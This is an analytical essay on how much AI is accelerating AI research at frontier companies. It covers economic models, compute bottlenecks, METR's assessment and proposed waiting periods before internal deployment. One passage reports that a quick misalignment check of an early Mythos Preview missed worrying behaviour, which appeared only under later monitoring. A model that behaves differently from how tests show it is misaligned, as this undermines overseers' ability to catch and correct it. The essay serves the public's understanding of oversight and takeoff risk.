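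Using one elasticity for every pair of tasks describes debugging poorly. The researcher can write more code and read fewer papers, but she can't write ten times as much code without debugging it. Suppose writing and debugging code have to stay in proportion, and only the two together can substitute for other work. If AI makes writing code ten times as fast and doesn't help with debugging, the 20 hours the two tasks take become 9.2, a speedup of 2.17. With a Cobb-Douglas function for the rest of the week, the overall speedup is the square root of that, about 1.47, compared with 2 in the table for the same help from AI.

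Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a more general form of Amdahl's law to a whole company, in which AI can do a share α of the research tasks and people must do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can speed up by at most:

*ceiling = (1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))*

If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is 0, the ceiling is 10. The ceiling rises to about 370 if σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, taken from Epoch AI's GATE model. It rises to hundreds of thousands if σ is 0.83, the top of the range. The remaining 10 per cent of tasks could therefore be a severe limit or hardly any limit, depending on σ.

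In Tadepalli's simulations, though, the tasks left to people were rarely what stopped AI progress from accelerating. With compute and human staff held fixed, progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of runs. Human-only tasks were the sole obstacle in 7 per cent. In 37 per cent, the only obstacle was that AI's research output per unit of computing power grew too slowly.

These results depend on Tadepalli's assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Each doubling of the horizon then removes about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. A two-hour check that needs good judgement would count as automated once the horizon passed two hours, even if AI were still bad at it. The simulations therefore can't show what happens if checking is automated later than other tasks of the same length.

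### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that merged code per person was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier baseline period, which it gives as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the choice among those years matters little. Output was already rising in 2025, so if the baseline includes that year, the increase since 2024 was more than eightfold.

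Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In July 2026, Kwa estimated the gain it implies. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Under a Cobb-Douglas model, researchers still spend half their time coding, so they produce eight times the code and the same amount of everything else. Their overall output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

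The half has to include debugging, since code normally has to work before anyone merges it. Kwa's starting figure therefore already reflects time spent debugging before the merge, but not time spent on faults that people find later. In the invented week, writing and debugging together take half the time. Counting only the 30 per cent spent writing would give 8^0.3, or 1.87.

For other elasticities, Kwa uses a general relation between code and research output:

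*M = s^σ × U^(1−σ)*

- M is the increase in the amount of code, here 8.
- s is the speedup in coding per hour.
- U is the serial labour acceleration.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work.

The amount of code rises by the hourly speedup, s, multiplied by the change in hours spent coding. If researchers divide their time well, the share of time they spend coding changes by a factor of (s/U)^(σ−1). Multiplying this by s gives the relation.

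| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Serial labour acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | | |
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The top row is impossible because a fixed mix of work limits how much code researchers can use. Suppose each project needs 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work. If coding took no time, a researcher could spend all 40 hours of the week on the other work and finish two projects instead of one. Two projects need twice as much code, not eight times as much. The formula gives the same limit, because M equals U when σ is 0, and by Amdahl's law U can't exceed 2 if AI speeds up only half the work.

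So either the mix of work at Anthropic has changed in a useful way, or much of the new code does little for research. Kwa favours the first explanation. He thinks coding is less than 23 times as fast per hour and still takes more than 17 per cent of people's time, which would put σ at 0.5 or above. That inference assumes researchers divide their time well. If they write a lot of code because it has become easy, σ could be lower. Records of how Anthropic's staff spend their time would help test this.

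The acceleration in the table changes so little partly by luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the estimate is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to that, so any σ between 0.5 and 2 gives a result within 3 per cent of 2.83. If code output keeps growing, the estimate will depend much more on σ.

The answer already depends heavily on how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumed half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and there is too little evidence on researchers' working hours to check this figure.

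### How much is the extra code worth?

AI may help less with the code that matters most. Kwa tried dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold increase in lines of code means AI speeds up low-stakes code 22.6 times and high-stakes code 2.8 times. The serial labour acceleration is then 2.49, and it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the divisions Kwa found plausible.

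AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who completed tasks both with and without AI added about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use it (95 per cent interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and splitting the code by stakes gives an acceleration of 1.84 to 2.08.

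Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. For wordiness to explain this later growth, AI's code would have had to become much wordier. Kwa accepts that this could happen if researchers no longer have time to read the code.

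Some of the new code may work but be of little use. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one quick check. If AI makes such code 25 times as fast to write, it is worth writing even if it has only a twenty-fifth of the value that would justify writing it by hand. A CES function partly allows for this, because each extra piece of code adds less than the last when σ is low.

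But the function doesn't account for people spending their time badly. Researchers may write code because it has become more fun, or because their company encourages it. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets faster, but he thinks wordiness is closer to a constant factor.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, agrees that staff could plausibly be working twice as fast but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The next table shows what that would mean under Cobb-Douglas and how much the result also depends on the share of time spent coding.

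| Increase in useful code | Coding was 30% of the time | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | 1.87x | 2.83x | 4.29x |
| 4.4x | 1.56x | 2.10x | 2.82x |
| 2.5x | 1.32x | 1.58x | 1.90x |

Rush also questions whose code the average covers. Anthropic divides the total by the number of people who contributed code in the past twelve months. If occasional contributors had stopped coding, the average would have risen without anyone working faster. Wilmers and colleagues found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, which is some evidence that a change in who contributes isn't the main explanation.

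Other assumptions make the estimate too low. If AI also makes non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's figure rises from 2.83 to 3.22. His central estimate of about 2.5 is reasonable if most of the new code is useful, but Rush's assumptions are hard to rule out from outside the company.

The count of merged code can also include work that a company has put off. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and it cites Amdahl's law to explain why. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change before anyone merges it. In the company's test on old code, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. Fixes for any bugs that still get through will add to the count of merged code.

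### From faster staff to faster progress

Even if staff work 2.83 times as fast, their experiments still have to share the same chips. Greenblatt's conversion for Redwood Research handles this with another Cobb-Douglas function:

*AI R&D uplift = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45*

Labour here means serial labour acceleration, and compute means the growth in experiment compute. With no extra compute, a labour acceleration of 2.83 would make software progress 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. With Greenblatt's weighting of two thirds software and one third larger training runs, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast.

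Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, with compute making up the rest.

| Labour exponent | Overall progress if staff work 1.58x as fast | If staff work 2.83x as fast | Labour acceleration needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10x | 1.24x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.19x | 1.51x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 1.25x | 1.71x | 3.7x |

In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help its staff about ten times as much as it then did to double overall progress. If AI was already making staff 4 times as fast, as the company's staff survey suggested, the required speedup is 40-fold, and Greenblatt's weighting implies a labour exponent of only about 0.25. He was very sceptical that speeding up labour 40-fold would only double progress. But the survey may have measured something other than speed. If the true speedup was 1.55-fold,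 as Greenblatt guessed, the required speedup is 15.5-fold, which implies an exponent of about 0.33.

A forecaster who combines this formula with Amdahl's law risks counting waiting time twice. The hours a researcher spends tending runs belong in the labour term. But if the forecaster also includes the nights the researcher spends waiting for chips, and then lowers the forecast because compute is scarce, the same shortage has been counted twice.

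The formula treats more chips as equivalent to faster ones, which Greenblatt acknowledges is a simplification. Like the AI Futures Model, it has no term for how long a run takes. Greenblatt trusts it only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

Compute is also growing. Kwa points out that if it triples every year, research effort under the formula grows by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year, even if staff get no faster. The growth in compute began before AI agents arrived, so it isn't part of AI's contribution, but it does ease the shortage of chips.

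Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The index combines many benchmarks.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start of that 16-point rise and had quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's survey found, productivity grew by about 9 per cent per point. This assumes that research effort also quadrupled. Under Greenblatt's formula, staff who work four times as fast produce only 2.15 times the research effort, which lowers the gain to about 5 per cent per point. Both figures are averages for the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

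### Can more labour replace chips?

Greenblatt's formula sets σ between labour and compute at 1. The next table shows how much this choice matters if a company gets ten times as much labour but no extra compute, and labour and compute start with equal weight.

| σ between labour and compute | Research effort with ten times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
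| 0.83 | 2.8x | about 30x |
| 1 | 3.2x | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | none |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the ceiling of about 30 in the second row. A ceiling that high would still allow very rapid progress. A σ close to 0 would limit research much more, because AI labour would then add almost nothing without more experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper between 2014 and 2024, while researchers didn't. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, then compute and researchers are good substitutes, but if they kept the ratio nearly fixed, they need both.

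Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, meaning that when compute became 1 per cent cheaper relative to staff, companies used about 2.6 per cent more of it per person. But the models that companies wanted to improve were also growing, so a useful experiment needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured compute by how many experiments it could support near the size of the largest models, σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

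The first result is in the bottom row of the table and the second is effectively in the top row. Both estimates use the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, so the difference comes from how compute is defined. One reason to doubt the first estimate is that σ shouldn't have changed so much when the size of training runs was taken into account.

The second estimate has serious problems too. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, a company could run the same number of large experiments every year, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research,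 and many of the wages are estimated from job advertisements and similar sources.

Past growth is another reason to doubt that σ is very low for raw compute. Since 2012, the computing available for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by three or four. If the two were strict complements, researchers would long ago have had more chips than they could use, but they still ask for more. This argument is weaker against the second version, because the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has changed much less.

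A company could also stop making its models larger for a while. If better algorithms then halved the compute needed to train a model of the same ability, the same chips could run twice as many experiments. Josephson, whose team at the University of Chicago studied past algorithmic improvements, found that this gain is limited because the improvements that help most in large models also tend to need the most compute to find and test.

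Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest. Companies may have found more improvements for large models because those were the ones they were looking for. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different improvements.

Whitfill and Wu also treat all researchers as equally able. An AI that designs much better experiments could get more from the same chips, even if adding more researchers like today's could not. Their data end in 2024, before agents did much research, so the data can't show how large this effect is.

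Whitfill and Wu helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers to estimate how much faster their team would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

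The managers' answers would have to be quite precise. Suppose that doubling both inputs doubles progress and that labour and compute matter equally. Doubling the researchers alone would then make progress 1.5 times as fast if the inputs were perfect substitutes, 1.41 times as fast if σ were 1, 1.33 times as fast if σ were 0.5, and no faster if they were strict complements. Managers could probably tell whether more researchers would help at all, but few could reliably tell 1.41 from 1.5.

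## Do testing and release slow the next round of research?

After a successful experiment, an AI company still has to train a model that includes the improvement. It then tests the model before its own staff use it widely, and again before releasing it to the public. The training run and the first round of testing directly slow the research cycle, because staff can't use the new model widely until both are finished. Testing for public release doesn't directly slow it if staff can use the model in the meantime.

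### How long does training have to take?

The large training runs described earlier took from about three weeks to several months. When researchers work faster, a company has a reason to plan shorter runs, because a run that starts later can use better algorithms.

Suppose a company wants the best model it can have T months from now, and its supply of chips stays the same. It spends the last L of those months on training. Its algorithms become more efficient at a rate g until training starts, and the run then uses the best ones available at that point:

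*effective compute = computing per month × L × e^(g × (T − L))*

The best length for a training run, L, is 1/g, where g is the rate at which efficiency grows. If efficiency doubles every four months, g is about 0.17 a month and the best run lasts 5.8 months. If research goes twice as fast, the best run lasts 2.9 months, and if it goes ten times as fast, about two and a half weeks.

So the wait for training can shrink as research speeds up, but a shorter run on the same chips loses some of the benefit of a larger one. The formula leaves out improvements engineers make during a run, which favour longer runs, and growth in the supply of chips, which favours shorter ones.

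### Models that staff used first

Claude Mythos Preview is the 2026 case with the clearest dates. Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, without releasing it to the public.

Before using the early version more widely inside the company, Anthropic checked it for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that its developers don't want. Staff from several teams ran about 12 sets of tests in parallel within 24 hours and found no coherent misaligned goals. This account comes from *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card, which is Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks.

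This check delayed internal use by about a day. It also missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Some of the most useful testing therefore took place while staff were already using the model, and didn't delay research. The number of staff hours the tests took isn't known.

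OpenAI also used its model GPT-6 Astra before general release. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding agent Codex, wrote in September that Astra had probably been OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage during that time. In the post, quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), he said productivity had risen so much that the company brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was praising his own company's product, and his example concerns launch dates, which don't measure research progress.

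Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, estimated the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models over a longer period. He used a METR chart that dates each internal model from when most employees could use it. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models averaged about 5 points ahead of the public ones on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Before their progress sped up, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year. At that pace, 5 points is about four months of progress, and at twice that pace it is about two.

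Public release still affects research indirectly. Sales pay for chips, and users find faults that the company's own tests miss. A company that releases late may lose customers to competitors, but it also keeps its best research tool to itself for longer. A company might also never release a model. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, describes a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would cost the companies revenue, but they could still use the models to help build the next ones.

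### Rules that add waiting time

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. A company can keep using a model internally during those 30 days.

Other government measures are harder to classify. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that in the same month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Taken literally, the order would also have covered the company's foreign staff.

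Outside assessors don't have to delay research either. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, on a schedule that didn't depend on any release. Anthropic has since brought in evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They can study a model while researchers use it, although company staff have to take time to help them.

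*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Parekh adds that Anthropic can use the model immediately for safety and security work, and that Amodei describes such steps as experiments, without a permanent commitment.

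The company also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, which delays the research cycle by at least six weeks, three times the new waiting period. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

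Capability research would lose some labour to safety work even if the schedule did not slip. Constantin reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that more than 100 people are moving to safety work, including some of the company's most senior capability researchers. Dozens of technical staff had already moved.

Others have proposed stricter waits. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes banning all internal use except safety testing for a period that would start at 10 days and might later rise to as many as 90. The wait would begin when the company registered a version of the model with an auditor, and the company could keep training the model during the wait. If training had to stop too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and unused improvements in algorithms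 would build up. The post also mentions an AI Futures Project idea to let only AI trained at least nine months earlier help with AI research.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would require 90 days of public use before a model could help build its successor. Brinton would let companies use only released models for their research. Under either rule, delaying public release would also delay research. If the government took its full 30 days before release, Patel's rule would keep a finished model out of capability research for 120 days.

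| Measure | Status | Length | Delays use in capability research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government access before release | Voluntary | Up to 30 days | No |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | In place | None set | No |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | In place | Until its misuse safeguards improve | No |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Adopted | 14 days | Yes |
| Amodei's waiting period for legislation | Proposed | 60–90 days | Yes |
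| annawang's testing period | Proposed | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Yes |
| Patel's public-use rule | Proposed | 90 days after release | Yes |
| Brinton's released-models rule | Proposed | Until release | Yes |
| AI Futures Project's idea | Suggested | 9 months after training | Yes |

Amodei's other proposals could cause delays of no fixed length. He would require a risk assessment whenever training or internal use of a frontier model begins, and would let government or licensed testers block internal training as well as releases.

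### The cost of a fixed delay

Suppose a research cycle consists of ten months of research followed by two months of testing. If AI makes the research five times as fast, the research takes two months and the whole cycle falls from twelve months to four, which is only a threefold speedup. Even if the research took no time, the two months of testing would remain, so the speedup couldn't exceed sixfold.

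This example assumes that research stops during testing, which overstates the cost. Researchers can carry on with the previous model, so they lose only the extra help that the new one would have given them. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then:

*research time lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1/k)*

| Wait | Time lost if the new model makes research 1.25x as fast | If it makes research 3x as fast |
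|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2 days | 0.7 days |
| 14 days | 2.8 days | 9.3 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 60 days |

If a new model is a modest improvement on the last, Anthropic's 14-day wait loses less than three days of research at the new model's pace, and a 90-day wait loses less than three weeks. The losses would be greater if each new model were a large improvement.

These waits would also limit how quickly models could build better successors. If each model has to wait 14 days before it can help build the next, at most 26 models can follow one another in a year, even if training and research take no time. With a 90-day wait, the limit is about four. Training currently takes long enough that a 14-day wait adds little, so it would matter mainly later, if companies could train much better models in a few weeks. Amodei defends the short wait on similar grounds, saying that even a limited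 delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

### Can AI shorten the testing?

AI could do much of the testing as well as the research. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems during the recent delay, and according to Parekh, its models found a large share of them. If AI also made testing five times as fast in the twelve-month example, the cycle would take 2.4 months, restoring the full fivefold speedup.

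However, stronger models may need longer tests and more human attention. annawang argues that their problems are harder to find quickly, especially when many agents work together, tasks run for a long time or the model has memory. The early test of Mythos Preview supports this. IST reports that Anthropic had been worried about long-running work across networks, which was hard to test in advance.

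*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that companies should slow capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who believe the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Anthropic expects monitoring and security to matter much more if AI becomes able to build its own successors.

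Both positions can be right about different tests. AI can search code for flaws or run thousands of short trials at once. But if a fault appears only after an agent has worked for two weeks, a hundred agents working for one day may all miss it. To find it sooner, testers would have to speed up the agent's work or recognise the fault from earlier signs.

AI's net effect on testing time could be small. Suppose AI makes one of the two months of testing five times as fast, while the other month, which depends on human judgement, doubles in length. Testing then takes 2.2 months instead of 2. With research five times as fast, the whole cycle takes 4.2 months, compared with 4 if testing hadn't changed.

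Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work while its models were already finding security flaws, which suggests that automation hasn't yet removed the need for people. Some of those staff may build tools that later reduce the need for human testers, but better tools wouldn't shorten a waiting period that the law sets in calendar days.

### Waiting time in the forecasts

None of the forecasting models described earlier has a separate term for testing before internal use. Davidson's 30 per cent allowance comes closest, but it doesn't cover long safety delays.

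The omission hardly matters if testing takes a day, as it did for the early version of Mythos Preview, but it could matter a great deal under a 90-day rule. If a takeoff required six rounds in which each model helped build the next, the waits alone would total about 18 months under that rule, compared with 12 weeks under Anthropic's current one.

Measured speedups don't include these waits either. METR assessed Anthropic's progress up to October 2026, so its estimate reflects whatever testing the company did before then. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR published its assessment on 5 November, more than three weeks before Anthropic announced the 14-day wait and the later start to training. Anyone extending METR's estimate into 2027 would have to allow for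 both delays separately.

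## How much faster has AI research become inside AI companies?

A bug that sets a company back a month makes its next model later or weaker, so measured progress reflects time lost to debugging and other overhead even if a forecast leaves it out. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The difference could arise because AI hasn't sped up debugging and checking, but it could also come from a shortage of chips or from staff misjudging how much faster they work.

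### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't say what the number measured. Greenblatt complained on Redwood Research's blog that readers couldn't tell what question staff had answered, how long they had thought about it, or how much Anthropic believed the result.

The wording mattered because Greenblatt said a serial labour acceleration of 4 would cut his median wait for an Automated Coder from about four years to about 1.3. He guessed that the acceleration was 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering alone. He thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail had estimates closer to 1.5 than to 4.

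Anthropic later published some of the missing details. It had polled 130 people from its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on without AI, which should exclude many of the "Cadillac tasks" that people take on because AI makes them easy. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

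Even an accurate answer to that question could overstate the gain in research. A researcher who runs four times as many experiments has four times the output, but the extra experiments may test ideas that she used to rank too low to try. To answer, people also have to imagine working in a way they may have given up. One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

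METR had already criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used as part of its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR said the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. In a survey of 16 people, for example, one answer is more than 6 per cent of the total. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report depended substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including the survey.

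A survey's result can depend heavily on who is asked and whether the mean or the median is reported. In an earlier Anthropic survey, heavy users of AI reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a discussion shared by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong. The gap suggests that a few people gave very high answers. The discussion included doubts that any of the figures were accurate.

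Timing people avoids some of these problems. In the pilot where people tried to speed up a training script, METR assigned Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to participants at random, so nobody could choose a task or a model that suited them. Participants worked about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. The measured time includes work on bugs and failed ideas but not waiting for runs, because METR counted only active human time. The pilot also doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI.

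### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster, run more experiments and often use several agents at once. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to scale up a system.

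OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks, but it didn't say how much more slowly. More experiments are better evidence of faster research than more code, because an experiment requires code that works well enough to run. But a careless experiment adds as much to the count as a decisive one.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) added the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to its measures, alongside lines of code and research experiments. Udinmwen's article on OpenAI's results, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours and succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained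 models).

At OpenAI, agents were better at watching over training runs, which is one kind of overhead, than at some of the hardest coding. That complicates the idea that AI speeds up coding first and leaves the overhead to people. But a success rate of 79 per cent still leaves work for people, because if nobody knows in advance which checks an agent will get wrong, a person may also have to look at many of the ones it gets right.

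### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't depend on staff judging their own speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

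The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR compared how quickly AECI scores rose before and after October 2025, including scores for models that Anthropic never released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used Anthropic's scores for these models and didn't ask to try the models itself.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
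|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x, though 1.3x or 3x wouldn't surprise it |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, which would raise its models' gain from 15.5 points a year to about 29.

The 95 per cent interval is narrower than the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

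The lower result with all developers' models is hard to interpret. One explanation METR suggests is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case including those other models may distort the comparison.

Anthropic progressed fairly slowly for part of the time before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos Preview was one large step and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed.

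These figures all concern well-specified tasks with gradable answers. If models improve more slowly at choosing experiments or noticing suspicious results than at these tasks, AECI will overstate their progress at research. But it still reflects the effect of overhead in making the models, since a discarded training run adds nothing to the next model's score, whatever the benchmarks test.

### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

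METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but said it was substantially uncertain about this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The cause may have differed between teams.

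Because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, readers can't check how METR weighed these explanations. METR says Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered. The redacted evidence might not settle the question, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

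METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, which is some evidence that debugging, checking or waiting for chips won't soon become a hard limit. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so it's unclear how closely METR looked at the time people spend checking results.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's, although its public wording was more cautious. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

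The difference between "below 2" and "about 2" matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. Cotra quotes the policy's two conditions for dramatically accelerated progress. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

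In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, though she hadn't seen the unredacted report.

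### Did extra chips do half the work?

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration. In his reply of 28 November, Tadepalli argues that this leaves out the compute used for experiments. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas worth testing, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips. Once he counts the extra chips separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

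His calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. Each extra chip then becomes more valuable, because researchers have more good ideas to test on it. If the price of chips stays the same, the formula implies that the company should use K times as many, and software progress becomes K times as fast.

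Under Greenblatt's weighting, software research has to go 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. The company could get there in two ways:

| | Staff speedup | Extra experiment compute | Software research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.3x | none | 2.5x |
| AI and matching compute | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |

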